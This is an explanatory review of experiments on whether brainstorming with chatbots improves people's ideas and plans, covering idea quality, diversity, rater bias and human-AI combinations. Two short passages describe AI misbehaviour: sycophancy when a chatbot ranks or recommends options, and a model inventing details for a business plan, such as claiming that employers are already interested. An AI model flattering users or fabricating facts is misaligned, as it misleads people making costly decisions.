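# How AI brainstorming partners affect the quality of human plans

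## What would count as a better plan?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue and answer text. Many people now use chatbots as brainstorming partners, typing in a rough idea, a plan or a decision they face and working on it in conversation. Researchers have tried to measure how this affects the result. Their answers depend a good deal on what they measure, because a plan passes through several stages, and a chatbot can help at one stage and do harm at another.

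Take Ana, a bookkeeper who repairs bicycles at weekends. She has $30,000 in savings and is wondering whether to leave her job and start a repair business from a van.

### Four stages of a plan

Generating options comes first. Besides the van, Ana could rent a stall at the railway station, service a large employer's bicycles under contract, keep her job and do repairs in the evenings, or leave things as they are. A chatbot can add twenty more options in a minute, at almost no cost. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual cost of one idea inside a company at tens to hundreds of dollars, including meetings, travel and overheads.

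Then she has to test the options. If the van costs $1,500 a month to run and each repair leaves her $30 after parts, she needs 50 repairs a month to break even. A chatbot can do that calculation, list ways the business could fail, and look up competitors if it has web search. But its estimate of how many nearby commuters would pay is a guess until she asks some of them or takes the van out for a few Saturdays. Approving a plan before any such test is premature validation.

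Choosing means settling on one option, which may be to stay a bookkeeper. A chatbot can rank the options or recommend one, and sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or favour the view the user has shown) could do the most damage here. The last step is to work out the plan in detail, including prices, opening hours, insurance, permits and a monthly cash forecast. A chatbot produces all of this quickly, even for an option that Ana never tested.

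People move back and forth between these stages when they plan, but separating them helps when reading the research. For example, an experiment in which people list product ideas for fifteen minutes is poor evidence on whether Ana should resign.

Who does the work also matters. In some studies, an LLM writes ideas alone and people only judge them. In others, people write ideas with an LLM's help, or take a chatbot's advice and then make a decision. Even within one experiment, the result can depend on whose ideas are counted. In *Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* (2025), 75 people brainstormed in an app, and some could ask an LLM for ideas. People and the LLM together produced more ideas than people working alone, and their ideas were more varied, novel and valuable. When the researchers counted only the ideas that came from people, those with the LLM did no better than those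 without it, and may have produced fewer ideas.

### Outcomes that can pull apart

Idea quality means how good one idea or plan is. Researchers measure it by asking blind raters or likely customers, or by looking at later results. For a set of ideas, they can report the average or the best, and one can rise while the other falls. Suppose raters score Ana's own five options 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9 out of 10, and five options from a chatbot 6, 6, 6, 7 and 7. The chatbot's list has the higher average (6.4 against 4.6), but its best idea is worse (7 against 9).

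Ana will start one business at most, so the quality of her best idea ought to matter more to her than the average. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, likewise argue that most companies would prefer 99 bad ideas and one outstanding one to 100 that are merely good. In their account, success depends on the number of ideas, their average quality, how much their quality varies, and how well people can tell good ideas from bad.

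If idea scores follow a bell curve with average m and standard deviation s (the standard deviation, or SD, is the usual spread of scores around their average), the best of 5 independent ideas will score about m + 1.2s on average, the best of 20 about m + 1.9s, and the best of 100 about m + 2.5s. Extra ideas keep raising the best score, though by less and less, and they raise it more when quality varies a lot.

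That calculation assumes the ideas are independent. Twenty variations on a repair van are closer to one draw than to twenty, which is one reason to care about idea diversity, or how much the ideas in a set differ from one another. Researchers usually measure it with software that compares the texts. Among the product ideas that Terwiesch and colleagues studied, an adjustable book holder and an adjustable laptop stand count as similar, while a strap that fixes a water bottle to a backpack is very different from both. Novelty is a property of a single idea, so five novel ideas can still be much alike. The same researchers measured novelty by asking people how new a product seemed compared with others they had seen.

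Ana also has to pick well. Selection accuracy is how often people pick the best of the ideas in front of them. If she picks at random, her own list gives her a 4.6 on average and the chatbot's list a 6.4. If she reliably picks the best idea, her own list gives her a 9 and the chatbot's a 7. So a study that scores only the lists can't show which one is better for her, because that depends on how well she picks.

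Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. If a hundred people like Ana each say they are 80% sure that their business will cover its costs in the first year, and 80 of the businesses do, the group is well calibrated. If talking with a chatbot raises everyone's confidence to 95% and still only 80 businesses cover their costs, the group's calibration has got worse, even though the plans are no worse than before.

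Ana presumably cares most about what happens once she carries the plan out, including her takings, her profit and whether she is still trading two years later. These outcomes are also the hardest to study. They take time to appear and depend partly on luck, so researchers need many businesses to see a difference. And if a chatbot rightly persuades Ana to keep her job, she has no takings to compare. But a twelve-page plan with a neat cash forecast may please raters and make Ana more confident without increasing the number of commuters who need a bicycle repaired.

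### How an experiment isolates the effect

People who plan with chatbots might run better businesses only because they were more careful to begin with. Researchers address this with random assignment, letting chance decide who gets the chatbot, so that with enough people the groups differ in little else. The people who do the same task without a chatbot form the no-chat control group.

In a blind rating, raters do not know which group an idea came from, so their opinion of AI cannot affect the score. Terwiesch and colleagues compared ideas that business students had written in 2021 with ideas from GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in March 2023. About 20 college-age Americans rated each idea, in random order, on a five-step scale from "definitely would not purchase" to "definitely would purchase". Blinding does not hide writing style, so an LLM's ideas might score higher just because they are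 better written. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4 rewrite the students' ideas in its own style. Average purchase intent changed by less than one percentage point, which suggests that the raters were responding to the ideas rather than the writing.

Because studies use different scales, researchers often report effects in standard deviations (SD), which means dividing the difference between two groups by the usual spread of scores. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to do professional tasks with one of 13 LLMs or with none, and experienced peers graded the work on a seven-point scale. The average grade was 3.32 without an LLM and 3.91 with one. That gain of about 0.6 points came to 0.34 SD, so the SD must have been roughly 1.8 points (0.6 divided by 0.34). If grades followed a bell curve, a gain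 of that size would move someone from the middle of the control group to above about 63% of it. This is a useful improvement, but the two groups would still overlap a lot.

An effect size means little until one knows what the other group did.

| What the other group does | What Ana can learn from the comparison |
|---|---|
| Works alone | Whether a chatbot adds anything to her own thinking |
| Uses web search | Whether the conversation adds anything beyond access to information |
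| Talks to a colleague | Whether a chatbot can stand in for another person with ordinary knowledge |
| Consults an expert | Whether she can save the adviser's fee without getting worse advice |
| Uses a chatbot with different instructions | How to use a chatbot, supposing she uses one anyway |

Working with a chatbot could easily produce a better plan than working alone, but a worse one than spending an hour with someone who has run a repair shop. Likewise, a test of two sets of instructions can show that one is better without showing that either produces better plans than having no chatbot.

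### What happens when people brainstorm with people

Psychologists studied brainstorming partners for decades before chatbots existed. In 1953, the advertising executive Alex Osborn set out four rules: produce as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, combine and improve them, and hold back criticism. He claimed that the average person following these rules could think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

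To check this, researchers compare a group that talks together with the same number of people working separately, whose ideas are pooled with duplicates counted once. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) listed 22 such experiments. People working separately produced more ideas in 18 of them. The other four found no difference, and all four used groups of two, the same size as a person working with a chatbot. People working separately also scored higher when researchers added up the quality of all their ideas, but that total rises with the number of ideas, and other measures of quality showed no consistent pattern.

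Diehl and Stroebe tested three explanations for the gap: people coast on others' efforts, fear judgement, or lose ideas while waiting their turn to speak. Coasting and fear both had some effect, but neither came close to explaining the gap. People produced more ideas when they expected to be assessed individually, and fewer when they expected judges or peers to evaluate their ideas.

Groups produced fewer ideas because members had to wait for their turn to speak. In the last experiment, 60 students in sets of four suggested ways to reduce unemployment in Germany. Four students who talked together produced 56 ideas on average, and four who worked separately produced 106. Other students sat in separate rooms but could speak only when a panel of lights showed that nobody else was. They averaged only 38 ideas per set if they could hear one another and 46 if they could not. There were only three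 sets of students in each condition, but the difference is very large. The groups that talked together also had time for more ideas, since talk filled only 73% of their sessions. According to a later review of this research, *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups* (2010), waiting interferes with thinking, but other people's ideas can also stimulate it.

A chatbot does not make Ana wait her turn, so the largest of these losses should disappear. Coasting may well remain.

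Producing more ideas did not lead people to choose better ones. In *Productivity is not enough* (Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe, 2006), people who generated ideas separately produced more ideas, and more original ones, than people who worked together. Yet the ideas they selected were no better, and selection overall was not significantly better than chance. Girotra and colleagues tried a mixed method in which four people first worked alone and then met. In 30 minutes they produced about 28 ideas, against 12 for a group that met throughout, and the ideas were better on average. But the groups' rankings of their own ideas barely matched those of outside judges, with a correlation below 0.2 at best, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Much of the mixed method's advantage disappeared once the groups had picked their ideas. This may be partly because people prefer feasible ideas to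 original ones, as the 2010 review reports. If a chatbot gives Ana forty options instead of ten, she has more to choose from, but choosing is the task these groups did badly.

### Results from older models

Most published experiments on brainstorming with chatbots used models that newer ones have overtaken. Terwiesch and colleagues generated their main set of GPT-4 ideas in May 2023, and the journal accepted their paper in July 2026. Research on LLMs in general has the same problem. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications that evaluated LLMs. Of those from 2026 whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after the successor's release. Slow publishing is only part of the cause. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that the median paper used a model well behind the best one available at the time of testing, and that the gap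 is growing.

Findings about older models can still be true, as Gringras and Salahshoor point out, but how far they carry over to a newer model is uncertain and depends on the kind of finding. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, suggests that claims about what models can do, or which is best, go out of date fastest, while findings about trust, working habits and other effects on people often last longer. Nobody has yet validated this proposal, but it seems sensible. If GPT-4's business ideas were worse than an expert's in 2023, that is weak evidence about a current model. A finding that people tend to take the first suggestion they see should hold up better, although the harm from doing so shrinks if first suggestions improve.

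In Merali's experiment with 13 models, the quality of the models' own output rose with training compute, but the quality of what people produced with them stayed flat. People working with a better model therefore won't necessarily produce better plans. This may depend on the task. An earlier paper by Merali (2024), also called *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, found that a tenfold increase in training compute raised the grades of 300 professional translators by 0.18 SD.

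Even when models work alone, their output does not improve steadily in every respect. Terwiesch and colleagues found that most later models produced a more varied set of product ideas than the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The exception was o3-mini, an OpenAI model from January 2025, which repeatedly suggested desk organizers.

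## Are ideas and plans made with a chatbot better?

On short creative tasks, raters often prefer ideas that an LLM wrote alone to ideas from people. People who work with an LLM also come up with better ideas, though the improvement is usually smaller than that result would suggest. Researchers have tested whole plans much less than single ideas.

### Ideas that an LLM writes alone

The product-idea experiment by Terwiesch and colleagues is more useful than most because potential customers rated the ideas. The human ideas came from a 2021 course in which 50 MBA students thought up physical products for college students, to sell at $50 or less. The researchers randomly selected 200 of the class's several hundred ideas. They then had GPT-4 generate 200 more using the students' instructions. For half of these, the prompt also included six ideas that had done well in earlier years of the course.

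The researchers scored the five steps of the raters' purchase scale as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The students' ideas averaged 40.4%. GPT-4's averaged 46.4% without the examples and 49.3% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the 40 highest-rated ideas, GPT-4 wrote 35 and the students wrote 5. An idea from GPT-4 was therefore seven times as likely as a student's to be in the top tenth.

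The top tenth of ideas matters more to Ana than the average, provided she can recognise the weak ones and discard them. Terwiesch and colleagues compare an idea to a financial option, which its owner can decline to use. The comparison no longer holds after Ana has resigned and bought the van, because she can't then abandon a bad idea without losing a lot.

A small difference in average quality can also produce a large difference in the share of excellent ideas. Suppose the scores of two sets of ideas follow bell curves of the same width, and one set averages half an SD higher. If 2.5% of the weaker set scores above some high threshold, about 7% of the stronger set will. GPT-4's lead over the students was indeed largest among the highest-rated ideas.

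These are still opinions about short descriptions, and saying in a survey that you would buy a gadget is easier than paying for it. With only about 20 raters per idea, some ideas must have reached the top 40 by chance, but this should not bias the comparison towards either side.

Other raters found GPT-4's ideas slightly less novel, scoring them 36.7% and 36.1% on a similar scale from 0% to 100%, compared with 40.6% for the students' ideas. GPT-4's ideas were also more alike. The students and GPT-4 wrote the same number of ideas that scored above the midpoint on both novelty and purchase intent. GPT-4 wrote more ideas that were appealing but familiar, while the students wrote more unusual ideas that few people wanted to buy.

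### Teams of LLMs against teams of people

In a different kind of test, newer models scored much higher than human teams on novelty. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 341 ideas from 114 human teams with 4,541 ideas from teams of LLMs. In an LLM team, several copies of a model, or several different models, propose ideas and in most cases discuss and revise them. The models were from 2025, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3. Teams had three or six members and worked on problems such as plastic waste, employees who quit, and an imaginary pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry". The human teams had up to 12 minutes per problem and submitted one idea for each.

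Five trained judges scored each idea's novelty and usefulness without knowing where it came from. The researchers converted both scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and multiplied them to get a creativity score. Multiplying favours ideas that do reasonably well on both. An idea with 0.9 for novelty and 0.1 for usefulness gets 0.09, while one with 0.5 for each gets 0.25.

The LLM teams averaged 0.30 and the human teams 0.15, a difference of 1.5 SD. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average LLM idea would score higher than about 93% of the human ones. Almost all of the lead came from novelty (0.53 against 0.31), since the judges found the two groups' ideas about equally useful. Adding the novelty and usefulness scores instead of multiplying them still gave a lead of 1.37 SD. The lead doesn't depend much on teamwork either, since single LLMs averaged between 0.25 and 0.31, depending on the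 model, still far above the human teams.

Hu and colleagues' finding about novelty looks like the opposite of what Terwiesch and colleagues found. Hu and colleagues used newer models, but they also told every team that judges would look for novelty, while Terwiesch and colleagues did not ask GPT-4 for it.

The human side of the comparison was fairly weak. More than half of the participants were students, they earned £15 for about an hour, and nothing suggests that they knew much about supply chains or plastic waste. They also talked in groups throughout, and Diehl and Stroebe found that students who did this came up with about half as many ideas as students who worked separately. The participants might have done better if they had first worked separately. The best LLM idea scored 0.77 and the best human idea 0.48, but there were 13 times as many LLM ideas, so their best would probably score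 higher even if the two groups were equally good. Comparing the top 5% of each group is fairer, and the LLMs still led by 0.53 to 0.37.

A smaller experiment with an older model gave a less one-sided result. *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 102 pairs of people with GPT-4 on three problems. In one version, one copy of GPT-4 proposed a solution and another criticised and scored it, and they repeated this until the score reached 10 out of 10, which took about four rounds. Raters judged these solutions more creative than the human pairs' on all three problems. When GPT-4 answered once, without revising, raters judged its solutions more creative than the human pairs' for improving a staff cafeteria and dealing with disruptive office parties, but not for getting society to save water. Two of the researchers also worked on the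 larger experiment, so the two results are not fully independent.

Revision may matter less with newer models. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, GPT-4.1's creativity depended a good deal on how the researchers organised the discussion, but o3's creativity hardly changed. Unlike GPT-4.1, o3 reasons through a problem before it answers.

### Whole business plans

A hundred-word idea leaves out most of what Ana has to work out. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, tested something closer to a full plan. They took ten plans that entrepreneurs had sent to a European start-up accelerator, which gives new companies money and advice. The accelerator had accepted five and rejected five. They gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model older and weaker than GPT-4, each entrepreneur's description of the problem, and it wrote the rest of the plan, covering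 the solution, the market and the way to reach customers. In February 2024, 250 people in the United States with investing experience rated the ten plans. For each plan, they saw either the entrepreneur's version or GPT-3.5's, without a label saying which it was.

GPT-3.5's plans scored 0.14 SD higher overall than the entrepreneurs' plans. Evaluators recommended about 57% of the entrepreneurs' plans for the accelerator, and recommended GPT-3.5's about five percentage points more often. GPT-3.5's plans scored 0.29 SD higher than the plans the accelerator had rejected, but about the same as those it had accepted. Their advantage was largest on writing quality and on the steps for carrying out the business (0.23 SD each), and they scored no higher than the entrepreneurs' plans on innovation.

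This early result comes from ten plans and a model that is now very old. The comparison may also have favored GPT-3.5. To match the lengths of the two versions, the researchers had it write several drafts of each plan, and one instruction told it to add details that investors like to see, such as information about the team and finances. GPT-3.5 had read only the problem section, so it would have had to invent most of these details. If a chatbot writes that three employers are already interested in a repair contract with Ana, her plan will look stronger even if that is false.

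The same researchers also tested whether an LLM can judge plans. They had one grade 138 plans from a business school's start-up competition, using the same criteria as the competition's judges, who were venture capitalists and other investors. The LLM's scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the judges' scores, so they accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the judges' scores. The LLM agreed with the judges more on the finances and the team than on innovation. Ana might learn from such a grade that her cash forecast is weak, but she would learn less about whether her idea is original. Agreement with the judges is also a limited test, because they may be wrong about which businesses will succeed.

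### People working with AI

Ana will probably not hand the whole job to a chatbot, so experiments on people who work with one are closer to her situation. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) is a meta-analysis, which combines many such experiments into one average effect. It covers 28 papers found by May 2025, and about half of the comparisons in them used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. On creative tasks, people with AI did better than people without it by an average of 0.27 standard deviations.

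They also found that AI working alone was, on average, no more creative than people. This average, which seems to conflict with the experiments above, combines very different tasks and models. AI did much better than people at suggesting unusual uses for everyday objects and much worse at creative writing, and some of the models, such as Alpaca and Koala, were weak even by 2023 standards. More than half of the comparisons (52 of 100) came from a single paper. The researchers checked the average by leaving out one comparison at a time, which doesn't test how it would change without all 52. When they applied a standard correction for missing studies, the average moved from 0.05 SD in favour of people to 0.36 SD in favour of AI, so it is too unstable to be good evidence about current models.

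The evidence that people gain from working with AI is somewhat stronger, although the gain is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero when certain comparisons are left out. A larger meta-analysis, *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement*, estimates the gain at 0.54 SD across 44 studies. It also reports a risk of publication bias, meaning that researchers may have published successes more readily than failures. If so, the true gain is smaller than this estimate.

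In both meta-analyses, people without expertise gained the most. Holzner and colleagues put the gain at 0.65 SD for laypeople and found no clear gain for academics or businesspeople. They also found a large gain for inventing products and almost none for creative writing. GPT-3.5 seemed to help people more than the newer GPT-4 did. But these patterns rest on many of the same experiments. Of the eight comparisons that used GPT-3.5, seven tested laypeople, and six of those came from one paper. The results therefore don't show that the older model is the better partner, or that professionals have nothing to gain. The consultants, analysts and managers in Merali's experiment gained 0.34 SD, and professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble also gained in a field trial.

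There is less evidence on recent models. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026), people wrote better essays with GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6 than without help, and having both models was not significantly better than having one. Both models came out after Holzner and colleagues finished their search. Writing an essay is quite different from writing a business plan, though, and an LLM did most of the grading.

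People working with AI can do better than they would alone but worse than the AI would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, measured both effects in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The table compares their results with those of the other meta-analyses. If a range includes zero, the effect could be due to chance.

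| Comparison | Average effect in SD (95% range) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone against people alone, creative tasks | -0.05 (-0.26 to 0.16) | Holzner and colleagues |
| People with AI against people alone, creative tasks | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.53) | Holzner and colleagues |
| People with AI against people alone, creative tasks | 0.54 (0.27 to 0.81) | *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement* |
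| People with AI against people alone, mostly decisions | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone, all tasks | -0.23 (-0.39 to -0.07) | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| The same, only tasks of choosing between options | -0.27 (-0.44 to -0.10) | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| The same, only tasks of creating something | 0.19 (-0.09 to 0.48) | Vaccaro and colleagues |

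Human-AI combinations showed a loss in performance when people chose between options and may have shown a gain when people created something. The gain on creative work could be chance, since it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically reliable.

The result also depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. In one set of experiments, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with the AI. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. When the task was to identify birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI was again right 73% of the time, but together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. If so, Ana's corrections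 should help where she knows more than the chatbot, perhaps about how people in her town get to work, and may do harm where she knows less.

ChatGPT was released only seven months before the end of the period they covered, so most of these experiments probably used other kinds of AI. In a newer experiment on choosing, *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, 348 people with experience of business decisions watched pitch videos from two start-ups and predicted which one would succeed. Some could consult the chatbot GPT-4o, in a November 2024 version that had information about the content of the videos but not about how the companies had fared. About 65% of those with the chatbot picked the right company, compared with 58% of those without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment used only one pair of start-ups and could easily have missed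 a modest benefit. People with the chatbot listed a wider range of pros and cons but also reported more information overload.

Holzner and colleagues note that recent studies of creative work found no significant gain when a person contributed to what an AI had written. But people have no special knowledge to bring to many of the tasks in this research, such as thinking of new uses for a brick. Ana knows her savings, her skills and how much risk she can live with, and a chatbot has this information only if she provides it.

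### Do raters just reward long, fluent answers?

Chatbots write fluently and at length, so their ideas might score well because of the writing. This happens when software rates them. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (2026) compared answers from ChatGPT-4o and from people. Human raters placed ChatGPT-4o between the more creative and the less creative people. Three automatic raters, one of which was ChatGPT-4o itself, placed it above both groups. When the researchers cut every answer down to its core idea, all three automatic raters placed ChatGPT-4o below the more creative people, although for one rater the difference was only marginally significant.

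*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) reports a similar weakness in LLMs that judge scientific ideas. The LLMs' scores shifted when researchers changed only the style of the text. People checked 320 pairs of texts to confirm that the substance had stayed the same. This is a reason to be careful with the essay results above, and with any grade a chatbot gives to a plan it helped write.

Human raters seem harder to sway. When Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite the students' ideas, the average length rose from 63 words to 82, but purchase intent barely changed. GPT-4's own ideas were only six to eight words longer than the students', and they still led after a statistical adjustment for length. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite every human and LLM idea in about 100 plain words before the judges saw it. Luan and colleagues asked both people and GPT-4 for 50 to 100 words. The LLM teams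 kept their lead in both experiments.

The business plans are a more doubtful case. Csaszar and colleagues matched the plans' lengths and corrected the entrepreneurs' spelling, but evaluators still thought GPT-3.5's plans were better written. Since the overall advantage was only 0.14 SD, style could account for a fair part of it. Style may also account for some of the average gain that Holzner and colleagues report. They compared experiments by model, task and type of participant, but not by whether the researchers controlled for length.

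Even the better controls are imperfect. Terwiesch and colleagues point out that MBA students are trained to pitch, so a rewrite by GPT-4 might help the ideas of weaker writers more. An LLM may also add substance of its own when it rewrites a thin idea in 100 words.

Controlling for length can also overcorrect, because some of the detail in a plan is part of its quality. A plan for a repair van that includes the cost of insurance is better than one that leaves it out, provided the figure is right. Raters can see the figure, but they seldom check it. They also cannot be sure how an idea will turn out once someone carries it out. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) tested this for research ideas, with mixed results.

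## Do chatbot users end up with similar ideas?

Researchers who compare whole sets of ideas usually find that chatbot users' ideas are more alike than those of people who didn't use one. Raters usually judge ideas one at a time, so they won't notice this similarity. It can be a real loss for a company collecting ideas from fifty employees, but it may not matter to someone starting a single business, who has little reason to care what strangers in other towns are planning.

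### Measuring how alike ideas are

To compare two ideas, researchers use software that turns each one into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. The software has learned from large amounts of text to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Terwiesch and colleagues used lists of 512 numbers. Each list can be pictured as an arrow, and the similarity of two ideas is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

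similarity(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₖbₖ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of the first arrow, which is the square root of a₁² + a₂² + … + aₖ². Two arrows that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and two at right angles have a similarity of 0.

Suppose the lists had only two numbers. Ana's repair van might be (4, 3), a repair stall (3, 4) and an online bookkeeping course (-3, 4). Each arrow has a length of 5. The van and the stall have a similarity of (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, the stall and the course (-9 + 16) / 25 = 0.28, and the van and the course (-12 + 12) / 25 = 0. The average is 0.41, so the set's diversity score is 1 - 0.41 = 0.59.

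Embeddings respond to wording as well as meaning. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, give an example about fitness ideas. Two people both suggested eating more fruit, but they worded it so differently that their ideas had a similarity score of only 0.37. An LLM's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. Since LLMs write in a more uniform style than people do, embeddings can make LLMs' ideas look more alike than they are.

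To check whether style and length explained the difference in diversity between the students' ideas and GPT-4's, Terwiesch and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite all 400 product ideas in one style and at matching lengths. At least 80% of the difference remained. Deng and colleagues avoided the problem by sorting ideas into categories and counting how many categories a set covered, and they still found a large gap between people and LLMs. The gap was more than twice as large under one common embedding measure, which compares each idea with the average of all the others, and slightly smaller under another. So the direction of the difference is fairly certain, but its size depends a lot on the measure.

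### Stories and toys

In the best-known early experiment, Doshi and Hauser (2024, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*) asked 293 people in the United Kingdom to write an eight-sentence adventure story for young readers. Some worked without AI, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had received help. Stories by writers who could ask for five ideas scored 8% higher on novelty and 9% higher on usefulness than stories written without AI. Usefulness meant suitability for the audience and for publication.

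The stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.9 points when writers could ask for one idea and by 0.7 when they could ask for five. These increases are larger than they sound, because scores for stories written without AI spanned only about 8 points. Writers with access to GPT-4 wrote stories about 5% closer to GPT-4's ideas, so they were probably building on what they had read.

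The writers could only press a button, which sent GPT-4 the same one-sentence request for everyone with the same topic. A conversation in which each writer adds something personal might lead to more variety. Doshi and Hauser also had no group that received ideas written by people, so their experiment does not show how much of the effect is specific to AI.

In *An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity*, Lee and Chung (2024) had people use ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) directly for tasks such as choosing a gift for a teenager, making a toy and finding new uses for unwanted things. Raters judged their ideas more creative than those of people who searched the web or worked without help. In *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the original data and got the same main results, with gains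 between 0.32 and 1.88 standard deviations.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) then reanalysed the same data to measure how similar the ideas were. Ideas from ChatGPT users were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 comparisons, according to *New in Nature*, an announcement from the Mack Institute, the research centre that Terwiesch co-directs. The most striking result came from a task to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Among ChatGPT users, 94% of the ideas overlapped with someone else's, while every idea from people working without AI was unique. Nine of the ChatGPT users independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

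The 45 comparisons come from five experiments, so they are not independent of one another. One experiment showed no clear drop in diversity. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, the researchers think its task may have left little room for variety. The toy task may have produced an unusually large drop, because everyone started with the same two objects and could type almost the same request.

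Lee and Chung published a reply in 2025. Terwiesch and colleagues, who include all three reanalysis authors, cite it when they concede that the original tasks were everyday ones, designed to assess individual creativity rather than the diversity of a group's ideas. They also concede that more research is needed on when LLMs reduce diversity. The ideas still overlapped, but someone who needs a present for a teenager is no worse off if a stranger in another city buys the same one.

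### Ideas that an LLM writes alone

In the comparison between MBA students and GPT-4, Terwiesch and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.22 among the students' ideas and 0.41 among GPT-4's. Adding examples of good ideas to the prompt raised GPT-4's figure to 0.43.

They then measured diversity in data from three other research teams. In one dataset, people and GPT-4 proposed business ideas about reuse and recycling. In another, 151 Americans and GPT-4 answered a creative problem-solving task. In the third, Dutch students and GPT-3, a model from 2020, listed unusual uses for objects. The LLMs' ideas were less diverse than people's in all three datasets, on all three measures. The gap was small for unusual uses, where similarity was 0.19 for GPT-3 and 0.17 for people. It was large for the recycling ideas, where similarity was between 0.45 and 0.64 for GPT-4, depending on the instructions,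 and 0.25 for people.

These tests compare one model with a crowd. Ana would want to know whether a chatbot's list is less varied than her own, and a comparison with a class of fifty students can't show that, because they have fifty different lives to draw on.

### Does it matter who has the idea?

People can also use an LLM to improve ideas they already have. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), native and non-native English speakers wrote metaphors alone, with ideas from an AI, or with an AI refining their own ideas. Receiving ideas made the metaphors more alike, while refinement preserved their diversity. But raters gave individual writers higher scores when the ideas came from the AI, so each writer had a reason to choose the method that made the whole set less varied.

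Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, got a less reassuring result for refinement. They asked people and Qwen3, a 2025 model from Alibaba, for very short stories or creative hypotheses, such as why the stars might be vanishing one by one. People suggested that an artist was erasing them, that a cloud was passing, or that aliens were draining their energy. Three sample answers from Qwen3 all involved some form of dark matter drifting across the galaxy. Answers were most diverse when people worked alone, less diverse when people edited Qwen3's drafts or Qwen3 finished theirs, and least diverse when they came straight from Qwen3.

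Nguyen and colleagues also give a formula for what happens as more people adopt the same AI. If a share x of people use it, the diversity of everyone's ideas together is

(1 − x)²H + x²A + 2x(1 − x)B

where H is the diversity among people without the AI, A is the diversity among its users, and B is the average difference between a user's idea and a non-user's. Suppose H is 0.8, A is 0.4 and B is 0.75. When half of the people use the AI, diversity falls from 0.8 to 0.675. When everyone does, it falls to 0.4. The second half of the adopters therefore do more than twice as much damage as the first half. Early on, the AI's ideas are at least different from everyone else's, which makes up for some of the sameness among its users.

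Some evidence also comes from outside experiments. *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends* compares 372,793 application essays submitted to four American universities before and after ChatGPT's release in 2022. The later essays used more varied words but expressed less varied ideas. This is what you would expect from the experiments, but a before-and-after comparison can't show that ChatGPT was the cause, since other things about applications may have changed in those years.

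### Why the ideas converge

An LLM gives each possible answer some probability and then in effect draws one at random, weighted by those probabilities. When a thousand people ask the same model the same question, many of them therefore get the same few likely answers. People also phrase their requests similarly, which Knowledge at Wharton reports partly explains the overlap among Lee and Chung's participants. If many bicycle mechanics ask what business they could start, the model will probably suggest a repair van to a lot of them.

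Training pushes an LLM towards typical answers. The model first learns to predict the next word in a huge mixture of texts by different people, so it learns something like an average of their views. Companies then train it further on the pooled preferences of many raters, which again favours typical answers.

Deng and colleagues contrast this with "knowledge partitioning" among people, who each know a different small part of all knowledge. A birdwatcher asked for a fitness product might propose a hiking app that follows migration routes, which few other people would propose. They distinguish this from fixation, in which someone's early ideas limit their later ones.

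To separate the two, they asked 99 people for ten fitness product ideas each, and gave the same task to a November 2024 version of GPT-4o in 99 fresh sessions. They sorted every idea by the fitness goal it served, the psychological need it met and the form the product took, which gives 810 possible combinations. The people's ideas covered 208 combinations and GPT-4o's covered 89.

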